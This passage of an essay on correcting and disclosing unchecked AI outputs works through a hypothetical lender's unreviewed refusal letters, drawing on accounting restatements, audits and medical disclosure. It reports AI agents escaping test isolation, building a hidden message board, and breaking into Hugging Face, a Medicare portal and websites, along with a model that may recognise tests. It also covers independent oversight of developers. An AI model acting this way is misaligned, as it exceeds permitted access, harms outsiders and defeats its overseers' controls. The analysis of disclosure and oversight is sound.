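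The July explanation was convenient for Anthropic, because a network setting is easier to correct than a model's behaviour. Anthropic had listed it among the differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's. But it then tested the explanation and publicly withdrew it within six weeks, so an internal review can correct a mistake that favours the organisation. Outsiders could not easily have tested the explanation in July, since they had neither the full transcripts nor the means to rerun the models.

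The lender can test its own system's explanations in a similar way. If a letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason for a refusal, a reviewer can check the applicant's income but cannot tell whether it caused the refusal. But the lender can rerun the application on the March software with a higher income. If the system still refuses, the stated reason was probably incomplete or false.

### METR's investigation

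In September, Anthropic also announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and could interview employees, who would be free to share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires transcripts, interviews, and the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour, and that such work could take months.

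Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November, and METR appears not to have published its findings by 5 December. On 23 November its *Updates* page listed no report on the four incidents, and on 5 December its home page featured none, though neither page lists all its work. Until METR reports, the September explanation depends mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

METR is a nonprofit, and its relationship with Anthropic differs from a consultant's. For example, it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). But METR still needs AI companies to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected METR's judgement. METR was reluctant to contest redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering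 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Anthropic's control over publication has affected some reviews more than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company could have vetoed or redacted their work but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the basis for its conclusions.

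Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. The objection about authority is the most serious, because it would apply even if METR's staff knew nobody at Anthropic.

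In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement is good evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but METR cannot force the company to act on its findings.

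Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. It also stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence will be hard for an evaluator that relies on the company for access to its models.

In a separate incident, two reviewers interpreted similar evidence differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious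 Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The first explanation is much more reassuring. With only one investigation, readers might not have known that the question was open.

### A division of labour for the lender

The team that ran the software in March should supply the records, answer questions and rerun applications on request, but should not decide which refusals were wrong. A separate team, perhaps from internal audit, should write the rules and manage the review. It should report to board members who had no part in buying the software.

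Lending staff from other teams should read all 12,000 applications. An AI model from a different developer should read them too, using the application and the March lending rules but not the letter. Neither should see the other's answer before deciding, and a senior lending officer should settle disagreements. If the model were as accurate as a human reader and made independent mistakes, the lender would get the benefit of double reading with about 12,600 human readings instead of 24,600. In practice the model will probably share some of the original system's errors, so it should never be able to clear a letter that a member of staff has flagged.

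An outsider should then choose and read 300 of the roughly 11,100 letters that both the staff and the model passed. A sample that size could miss rare errors, but it would probably reveal any widespread mistake that the staff and the model both made. The contract should guarantee access to the original records and let the outsider report to the board without the lender's edits. It should also fix the fee in advance, so that the outsider loses nothing by finding errors.

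## When must a past output be corrected or withdrawn?

The lender will need until late April to read all 12,000 refusals. It has to decide whether anyone may rely on the unreviewed letters in the meantime, and then what to do about each error it finds, including refusals that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

Companies have the same problem when they learn that a figure in their published accounts may be wrong. A *restatement* is a formal correction of those accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, has detailed rules on when a company must restate and how quickly it must warn investors.

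### Errors and changed estimates

The US accounting standard ASC 250 distinguishes errors from changes in estimates. A company makes an error when it miscalculates, misapplies an accounting rule, or overlooks or misuses facts that existed when it prepared the accounts. When new information changes an estimate, the company adjusts its current and future accounts but does not revise past ones.

Suppose a company expects 2 per cent of its customers not to pay, and 4 per cent don't. Its old accounts contained no error if the cause was a recession that began later, but they did if the company already had letters from the insolvent customers in its files. According to the accounting firm BDO's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections*, companies should ask whether the information is truly new or corrects assumptions that were inappropriate from the start.

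The lender can ask the same thing about a refusal. If the applicant found a better job in May, the March refusal was still right, and the applicant needs to apply again. If the applicant already had that job in March and the system ignored a payslip in the file, the refusal was an error.

ASC 250 has another category for changes of accounting method. BDO explains that a company may choose a different accepted method only if it is preferable, and that a company registered with the SEC must file a letter from its independent accountant agreeing that it is. Companies normally apply the new method to earlier years too, so that readers can compare them. This category is useful for AI because developers often replace models. If a newer model would have approved an application that the lender's March model refused, the refusal was an error only if it broke the lending rules that applied in March.

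### Which errors matter

An error in accounts is *material* if it would probably matter to a reasonable person who relies on them. Many companies and auditors used to assume that errors below 5 per cent were immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts that figure only as a first step. In its example, a company's managers and auditor conclude that they can ignore errors that inflated profit by 4 per cent. SEC staff reply that the percentage alone is not enough to decide whether the errors are material.

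A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, makes the company appear to comply with a loan agreement, or triggers a bonus for its managers. The company has to consider each error separately before adding them up, and cannot treat one as cancelling another. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit unchanged.

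The lender's estimated error rate of 3.85 per cent is below the old threshold, but it means that 462 people were wrongly refused. A small mistake in a single letter can also matter, because understating an applicant's income by $20 a month reverses a few decisions, even though it makes no difference to most. The lender also cannot offset wrong refusals against wrong approvals and report that it lent about the right amount overall.

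Immaterial errors may still need correcting, because US law separately requires companies to keep accurate records in reasonable detail. Under the SEC bulletin, what is reasonable depends on how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the rules are. Companies need not spend heavily on small errors, but leaving one uncorrected is unlikely to be reasonable if the correction costs little. Correcting AI outputs often costs little. For example, one short program may be able to correct the same misspelt street name in thousands of records.

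### Reissuing accounts or correcting them later

A company that finds a material error in its published accounts has to reissue them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. A "little r" restatement is for errors that were too small to matter in any one year but have accumulated. If a company has overstated its profit by $1 million a year for five years, deducting all $5 million now could distort this year's result. It can instead correct the earlier years when they next appear as comparisons in a regular report.

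Before reissuing its accounts, the company has to tell investors to stop relying on the old ones. It does this under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce important events, generally within four business days. SEC (2017) guidance lets companies put most such events in a quarterly or annual report if they are about to file one, but a non-reliance notice always needs its own Form 8-K. The company can file the notice before it has worked out the correct figures, so investors may learn that a number is wrong weeks before they learn the right one.

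Under the same guidance, if an error exists only in the machine-readable copy of the accounts, the company must correct that copy promptly but need not tell investors to disregard the accounts themselves. Likewise, if the lender's letter gives the right reason for refusing a loan but a broker's file gives the wrong one, only the file needs changing.

Companies have considerable discretion over which procedure to use. Chung and Cohen (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2019) note that there are no clear guidelines on when an error means investors should stop relying on past accounts, which raises concerns that companies disclose some errors where few investors will notice. The paper calls such disclosures "stealth restatements". The lender would be doing something similar if it changed a refusal in its database and kept no record of the original.

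### A failed control and a wrong figure are separate findings

A *material weakness* is a flaw in a company's financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a material error going uncaught. As at the lender, the flaw and the error can each occur without the other. For example, an employee may be able to both approve and make payments, but never have made a false one.

Under the US auditing standard, having to restate accounts for a material error is a sign of a material weakness in financial controls. But a material weakness does not by itself show that the accounts are wrong. Managers who know of one cannot describe their controls as effective, even if the accounts turn out to be accurate.

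The lender should therefore report the March failure even if all 12,000 refusals prove sound. The applicants went without a check the lender had meant to give them, and whatever caused the failure could cause another. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters even though its review had found no clearly concerning misuse. According to The Next Web, the company also said the discovery made other, similar problems seem more likely.

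The accounting rules are less demanding than this in one respect. A company's annual assessment covers its controls as they stood at the end of the financial year, so a control that failed in March but had been working reliably for months by December might not count as a material weakness. This helps investors who want to know whether they can trust the latest accounts, but it wouldn't help somebody who was refused a loan in March. An organisation that uses AI should therefore report on the whole lapse window.

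### The audits by BF Borgers

In May 2024, the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews that clients had included in more than 1,500 filings from January 2021 to June 2023 (SEC, 2024). At the owner's direction, staff had copied the working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings and approvals that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing for SEC filings, without admitting or denying the findings.

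The firm had 369 clients whose filings relied on its work in that period, and the SEC found that at least 75 per cent of those filings included deficient audits or reviews. Some of the remaining filings may have been properly audited, but an investor could hardly tell which. An accounting professor quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) said that "those audit opinions cannot be relied on, period". The clients' accounts had lost their assurance, the independent confirmation that makes investors more willing to trust them, although the SEC had not found that the accounts themselves were wrong.

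The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) set different requirements depending on how investors would use the accounts. In any new annual report, a different firm had to audit every year presented, including years BF Borgers had already audited. A company waiting for approval to sell shares needed new audits before the sale. Companies did not necessarily have to amend reports they had already filed solely because of the case, but they were supposed to consider whether they needed to. This was a sensible way to ration scarce auditors, but it left old reports in circulation that may contain no warning about the audit.

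Auditors were indeed scarce. Clients also had to announce BF Borgers' resignation or dismissal within four business days, and many had no replacement. Keohane (2024), in *Auditor changes roundup*, counts 149 clients that left BF Borgers in the second quarter of 2024 and 47 firms that took on at least one of them. At the end of September, many former clients were still looking for an auditor. The SEC (2024) gave some of them more time to file their quarterly reports. Reviewers could become scarce in the same way if a filter that hundreds of organisations buy from one AI vendor failed, since all of them would need reviewers at once.

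New audits had very different results. At Trump Media & Technology Group, the firm's biggest client, the new auditor confirmed a net loss of $58.2 million for 2023 (Quartz, 2024). Stran, which sells promotional products, restated its accounts for 2022 and 2023 after a new audit. Its 2023 profit of $35,000 became a loss of $385,000, a difference of only about half a per cent of sales. The reported value of its total assets fell by a fifth, from $61.6 million to $49 million. Among other errors, Stran had never done a proper full count of its stock, which a competent auditor would probably have noticed.

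Two companies are too few to show how common errors were among the 369. But before the new audits, investors had the same reason to doubt both companies' accounts, and only repeating the audits could show which accounts had errors.

### Four statuses for an unchecked output

The accounts in these cases were in one of four states, and an unchecked AI output can be given the same four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Example from accounting |
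|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Somebody has since done the missing check, and the output passed. | Trump Media's 2023 loss after the new audit |
| Usable with a warning | The check is still missing, but people may rely on the output if they know that. | Older reports audited by BF Borgers that companies did not amend |
| Corrected | The output was wrong, and a new version has replaced it. | Stran's restated accounts |
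| Withdrawn | Nobody should rely on the output, and it has no replacement yet. | Any accounts between a non-reliance notice and the restatement |

Before the review, every output in the affected set is either usable with a warning or withdrawn. The review should confirm or correct most of them. A few may stay withdrawn because the records needed to check them no longer exist.

A warning should have an end date, or it can become a way to avoid the review. It should also appear on the output itself, where people will see it. When a late check confirms an output, the record should give the date of the check and leave the original gap visible. If the lender filled in its March reading log in April, it would create the kind of record that BF Borgers' staff produced.

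Stran's restatement is a good model for recording corrections. For each figure, it lists the original amount, the adjustment, the restated amount and a reference to the error that caused the change. The lender could record the same details for each letter.

### Assigning the statuses to the refusals

A refusal's temporary status should depend on the harm an error would do to the applicant, whether a later correction could undo that harm, and who is still relying on the decision.

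Reliance is the easiest of these to deal with. On 26 March the lender can mark all 12,000 refusals in its customer files and stop its software from counting them against new applications. This takes little work and prevents a wrong refusal in March from causing another in May. In effect, the lender withdraws the refusals from its own use, but everyone else can still use them with a warning.

Withdrawing the refusals would mean reopening every application. If 462 refusals were wrong, the lender would raise the hopes of 11,538 people and then have to refuse them again, about 25 for every person it helped. Most applicants can still apply elsewhere, so a warning is enough for the three or four weeks that the reading takes.

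The 2,000 people who needed money for overdue rent or a debt in collection have more to lose, and a correction in late April may come too late to save somebody's home. Staff can read these letters first, in about four working days. This is better than withdrawing all the letters, because about 1,840 of the applicants would probably be refused again. But if an applicant has an eviction hearing tomorrow, or if staff could not start reading for a month, the lender should reopen the case at once.

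After the review, the statuses depend on what the readers found.

| Finding | Status | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal and its reason were right. | Confirmed | It removes the warning and records the date of the check. |
| The applicant should have received the loan. | Corrected | It replaces the refusal with an approval and updates every copy. |
| The refusal was right but gave the wrong reason. | Corrected | It keeps the result and replaces the reason. |
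| The application data is missing. | Withdrawn | It offers a new decision and disregards the old one. |

The wrong reason needs correcting because the applicant may act on it. An applicant who is told that their income is too low may spend a year trying to earn more when the real obstacle was an unpaid bill.

A confirmed refusal can still be wrong. Even if staff and an AI model both read every letter and make independent mistakes, about 48 of the 462 wrong refusals will be confirmed. The lender should therefore let applicants challenge a confirmed refusal as they could any other.

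### Anthropic's February risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from its models as very low. In August the company raised the rating to low, because the February report had left out the contractor platforms, where its biological filters were off. The Next Web describes this as an unusual case of one safety report correcting another. In accounting terms it was the correction of an error, because the platforms already existed in February.

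The August report also raised the rating from very low to low for misalignment, the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. The reason for this change was different. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. That resembles a changed estimate, which would not require correcting the February rating. Mowshowitz agrees with the change and writes that he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's main arguments.

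The distinction is not clear-cut, however, because the earliest break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had already happened, unnoticed, when the company published the February report. Under ASC 250, overlooking facts that existed at the time can be an error, so there is a case for re-examining the February misalignment rating too.

The company also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This is a change of method, and a company that changed an accounting method would normally apply the new one to earlier years, and its independent accountant would have to agree that the new method was preferable. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to loosen their rules, but thinks they should need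 much stronger reasons, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

Anthropic made its correction in its next regular report, published on 14 August. The filters were back on in April, so the company had apparently known about the gap for some months while its published rating remained "very low". By the standard of Item 4.02, this was slow. Even a one-step change matters, because the rating is the part of a risk report that most readers remember. In Anthropic's defence, the gap was already closed and its review had been reassuring. But Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and an earlier correction would have let them start months sooner.

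### Deloitte Australia's report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report reviewed the department's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

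The department published a revised version in October. Deloitte had removed the false material and disclosed that it had used an AI model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The false references were a small part of a long report, but they were still material because readers use references to check whether a claim has support. Replacing them does not show that the original claims were supported. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the claim had never been based on a particular source.

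The department in effect treated the whole report as corrected. That was justified for the references, but any recommendation that depended on an invented source should have been withdrawn until somebody redid the analysis from real evidence. BF Borgers' clients likewise had to find another auditor to repeat the work, because correcting the old working papers would not have satisfied the SEC.

### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

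The lender has to store the status of each letter where its other systems will find it, and tell applicants directly when a change affects them. It sent 12,000 letters in just over three weeks, each to a different reader who has no reason to look for a correction. A listed company, by contrast, publishes a few sets of accounts a year in a standard format, and investors know where to look for amendments.

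Materiality also works differently for loan refusals than for company accounts. Investors judge accounts as a whole, and the harm from an error is usually spread over many shareholders, whereas the harm from a wrong refusal falls entirely on one applicant. The overall error rate can help the lender's board decide how serious the failure was, but a low rate is no reason to leave any wrong refusal uncorrected.

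People or machines may already have acted on an AI output, and withdrawing it can then do harm. Suppose an AI agent's unreviewed code has been running in a lender's payment system for three weeks, and twenty later changes depend on it. Removing the code could stop customers' payments. Unless the code is exposing customers' data or losing their money, the lender may do better to leave it running under close watch while an engineer reviews it. High stakes are a reason to review an output early, but the decision to withdraw it should depend on whether keeping it would do more harm than removing it.

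An action that an agent has already taken cannot be withdrawn. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was soon gone from the public registry, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The organisation instead has to assign a status to each thing the action left behind, such as an infected machine, an open account or an altered record, and deal with each separately.

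## Who must be told, and when?

When the lender discovers the fault on 26 March, none of the 12,000 applicants knows that their refusal was sent before anyone had reviewed it. The brokers who hold copies, the software supplier and the regulators do not know either. All of them could use the news, but they need different information, and only some have a legal right to it.

| Audience | At the lender | What they need in order to act |
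|---|---|---|
| People the output concerned | The 12,000 applicants | Which decision went unchecked, when they will hear more, and how to get an urgent case read sooner |
| Customers who relied on it | Brokers who advise clients on the basis of the lender's decisions | A list of the affected decisions, so that they can mark their copies |
| Outsiders it affected | Other lenders that saw the refusal in a shared credit file | What to disregard or correct, and enough detail to find it in their own records |
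| Regulators | The financial and data-protection authorities | The dates, the numbers, the cause, and whether other firms may have the same fault |

The supplier belongs on the list too, because other lenders may have installed the same update.

Outsiders are usually in the weakest position. The law firm Lowenstein points out that in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the party that caused the incident held most of the evidence and examined it only after another event prompted it to. The firm suggests that companies check whether their contracts require AI suppliers to notify them of incidents that spread from the suppliers' systems to their own. This is good advice for customers, but it doesn't help organisations that have no dealings with the AI's operator.

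### What the law requires

Most legal deadlines depend on harm or a serious risk of it, so a failed control alone often triggers no duty. The table shows the main European and US rules as of December 2026. In the EU's AI Act, a *provider* supplies an AI system and a *deployer* uses it. The act lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as *high-risk*.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Does a control failure without known harm count? |
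|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (not yet in force for credit systems) | A provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the act. | Immediately | Yes, if the failure means the system no longer complies |
| AI Act, Article 26 (not yet in force for credit systems) | A deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or identifies a serious incident. | Without undue delay for a risk, immediately for an incident | Yes, if it creates such a risk |
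| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes a serious incident. | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of security exposes, alters or loses personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely. | 72 hours, to the data-protection authority | Only if it involves such a breach |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The breach is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. | Without undue delay, to those people | Only if it involves such a breach |
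| California's SB 53 | A developer of frontier models discovers a critical safety incident. | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In one narrow case |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | In the same narrow case |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so Articles 20 and 26 do not yet apply to the lender or its supplier. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has no practical effect on the lender before then either, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them start on the same date.

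Once these rules apply, the supplier will have the stricter duty. A high-risk system must allow effective human oversight, so an update that silently removes it gives the supplier good reason to think the system no longer complies. The supplier would then have to fix the system and tell the lenders that use it, even if every refusal was right. The lender's duty would depend largely on what the refusals contained. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrong refusals that discriminated against one group could trigger the 15-day deadline, but scattered arithmetic errors probably would not.

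The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies. A letter that gives an applicant somebody else's name and income is a breach of personal data, but a letter is not a breach merely because nobody reviewed it before it was sent. The lender could therefore have to report a single misaddressed refusal to the authority within 72 hours, but none of the other 11,999.

Ordinary US credit law imposes a more direct duty on lenders. Regulation B requires them to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and to correct an inadvertent error in such a notice as soon as possible after discovering it. Here too, a missed check doesn't trigger the duty to correct unless the stated reason was wrong.

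SB 53 covers only developers of the most powerful models. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That might include an agent switching off its monitor and denying it, but not an engineer switching off the same monitor by accident. SB 53 does require some reports, but they go to California's emergency services office and not to the public. Fortune (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

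Article 55 of the AI Act, which is in force, also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines Fortune gives, 15 days or two for the most severe cases, come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even this duty may not cover the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had never released it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

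### When the clock starts

A short deadline means little if the organisation can choose when it starts. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes "aware" of the breach. European data-protection authorities take this to mean being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a brief investigation first. California's 15 days start on discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours will start when a developer learns of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. All three deadlines can start before the organisation has a full explanation or a final count.

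The laws refer to the organisation as a whole, but the first person to notice a problem is often a junior employee who does not recognise its importance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened before the break-in. Models being trained and tested in isolated environments discovered that they could reach the internet through a system that supplied software packages, and that they could use it as a message board by leaving files for one another. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When the system failed in early July, the leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the system rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the models had made a new one.

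Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another warning in between, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. So some employees knew about the board eight days before the July response, but the people in charge of that response apparently did not.

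The table shows when a 15-day deadline would have expired if it had started at each of these points.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff had seen | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents with forbidden internet access and a message board | 10 June |
| 27 June | An alert traced to agents moving through the network | 12 July |
| 5 July | A security incident after the package system failed | 20 July |
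| 20 July | A link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in | 4 August |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, one day after making the link. This was very fast counting from the link, but it took about eight weeks counting from late May.

In this incident, the agents did not enter another company's systems until 9 July. Before then, the control failure had caused no known harm to outsiders, so a law that depends on harm would have required no report. A duty to report the failure itself might have made someone senior describe the problem to a regulator a month before the break-in. The objection is that test environments often fail in small ways, and a regulator who received a report of every failure could easily overlook the important one.

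An internal deadline avoids most of that difficulty. Anyone who sees a control failing should have to tell one named person within a day, and that person should have the authority to stop the system. If one of the lender's readers had told a supervisor on 12 March that refusals had stopped arriving, the lender could hardly claim that it first learned of the failure on 26 March, by which time about 7,000 more letters would have gone out. The lender should promptly record who noticed what, and when, because people's memories can shift to fit the official date.

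### Two notices that came months late

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

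Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, OpenAI was unaware of the incident for up to 54 and knew about it for at least 29. The late discovery was a failure of monitoring, but the delay after it is harder to excuse, because the portal presumably still had the weakness the agent had used and only Services Australia could repair it.

OpenAI also sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent. A public inbox is a normal place for a researcher to report a weakness, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent. It should have phoned the agency's head of security and kept trying until somebody confirmed that they understood.

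The email's content was better than its timing. It described what the model had done on the server, said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. The agency could use all of this to check its own systems.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. His government plans to penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. It has also accepted a recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour. A time limit that started at discovery could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the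 54.

The other case took almost as long, for a different reason. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

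*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip after more than two months, so less than three weeks of the 81 days fell between discovery and notice. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The spam filter prevented any harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on that in July. If detectives had received the tip, they might have spent the weeks before the October notice pursuing a false lead.

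An organisation that doesn't disclose an incident also risks having someone else reveal it. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face break-in, and one said it had refused to answer. Later that month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of other concerning behaviour. The framework is useful but voluntary, and the wiki episode gave outsiders less reason to trust it.

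### Tell everyone, or only those found harmed?

The lender could read all 12,000 refusals first and write only to the applicants whose letters were wrong. This would spare more than 11,500 people a worrying letter about a correct decision. It would also leave out about 48 people whose wrong refusals even a double reading would miss, and they would never learn that they had a reason to object.

Telling everyone would not necessarily reach those 48 either. At the foreclosure review's response rate of about one in eight, the lender would receive about 1,500 requests, only six of them from people its review had missed. More of the 48 might write, since somebody whose payslip the system overlooked has a reason to. Even if all 1,500 needed a fresh reading, the work would take about three working days, which is worth spending for six loans and to let the other applicants know what happened.

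Hospitals have more experience of this choice, because they sometimes discover that dirty equipment or an incompetent doctor may have harmed thousands of patients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has presumed that everyone exposed should be told if at least roughly one patient in 10,000 is likely to suffer an effect that needs treatment. A refused loan is usually less serious than an infection, but about one in 26 of the lender's refusals is wrong, which is almost 400 times the department's threshold.

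The main argument against telling everyone is that it causes anxiety for no benefit. Prouty, Foglia and Gallagher tested this in *Patients' Experiences with Disclosure of a Large-Scale Adverse Event* (2013), a survey of patients whom a Seattle hospital had told about a very low risk from incompletely cleaned endoscopes. Of the 127 who replied, 98 per cent thought the hospital had been right to tell them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because fewer than half of the patients replied, and they did so four years later, when they knew how things had turned out. Patients can also think a hospital was right to tell them even if the news caused them weeks of distress.

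Failing to tell people about findings that affect them can damage trust, as happened with cervical screening in Ireland. The screening programme re-examined the earlier tests of women who later developed cancer and found 209 whose results should have led to faster treatment or further tests. In 2018 it emerged that 162 of them had not been told. The programme's guidance had allowed doctors to withhold the findings if they thought disclosure would do more harm than good. The scandal damaged confidence in the whole programme, including among women whose tests had been read correctly.

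The government's response also shows how a broad notice can go wrong. The government offered a free repeat test to any woman who was worried, and tens of thousands accepted. The laboratories could not keep up with demand, and many women waited months for results, including those who were due for a routine test. An offer to everyone needs enough staff to handle the demand and a way to put urgent cases first.

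Telling only the people who seem to be at risk requires knowing who they are. In England, the breast surgeon Ian Paterson performed unnecessary and incomplete operations for years before he stopped operating in 2011. Hospitals recalled his patients in stages, but a public inquiry that reported in 2020 still had to recommend that the hospitals check whether they had contacted every patient.

The medical cases support telling all 12,000 applicants. It is better not to notify everyone when the affected group is enormous, errors are extremely rare and the recipients could do nothing with the information, as when a chatbot has given unfiltered answers about the weather.

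### At once, or after the review?

Waiting has an advantage because early notices often contain mistakes. Anthropic sent its first notices four days into its search, before it had found the fourth incident. An applicant who hears in March that some refusals may be wrong will immediately ask whether theirs was, and the lender will not be able to answer. Two letters also cost more than one and give people more chances to misunderstand.

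But applicants are making decisions in the meantime. One may accept an expensive loan on 2 April that they would have postponed if the lender had written to them on 31 March. Another may have a hearing about unpaid rent the following week. Applicants also know things that aren't in the file, such as whether they sent a second payslip, and the lender can use this information only if it arrives before the reading ends.

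The law already accepts incomplete first reports. The GDPR allows an organisation to give information to the authority in phases, the AI Act allows an initial incident report before a complete one, and US companies tell investors to stop relying on accounts before they know the correct figures. The lender can do the same for applicants if it tells them in the first notice what it doesn't yet know and when it will send the second. Some borrowers in the foreclosure review got no such notice and heard nothing for months after applying.

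The lender should therefore write to all 12,000 applicants within a few days of 26 March, starting with the 2,000 most urgent cases, and telephone any applicant with a court date. If a notice could create a new danger, for example by revealing a weakness that criminals could exploit, the lender should first tell the people who can repair it, then tell everyone else as soon as the repair is done. It should not delay a notice to avoid embarrassment.

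### The lender's notices

The first notice should fit on one page, and a few people outside the lender should read it before it goes out. It could read as follows.

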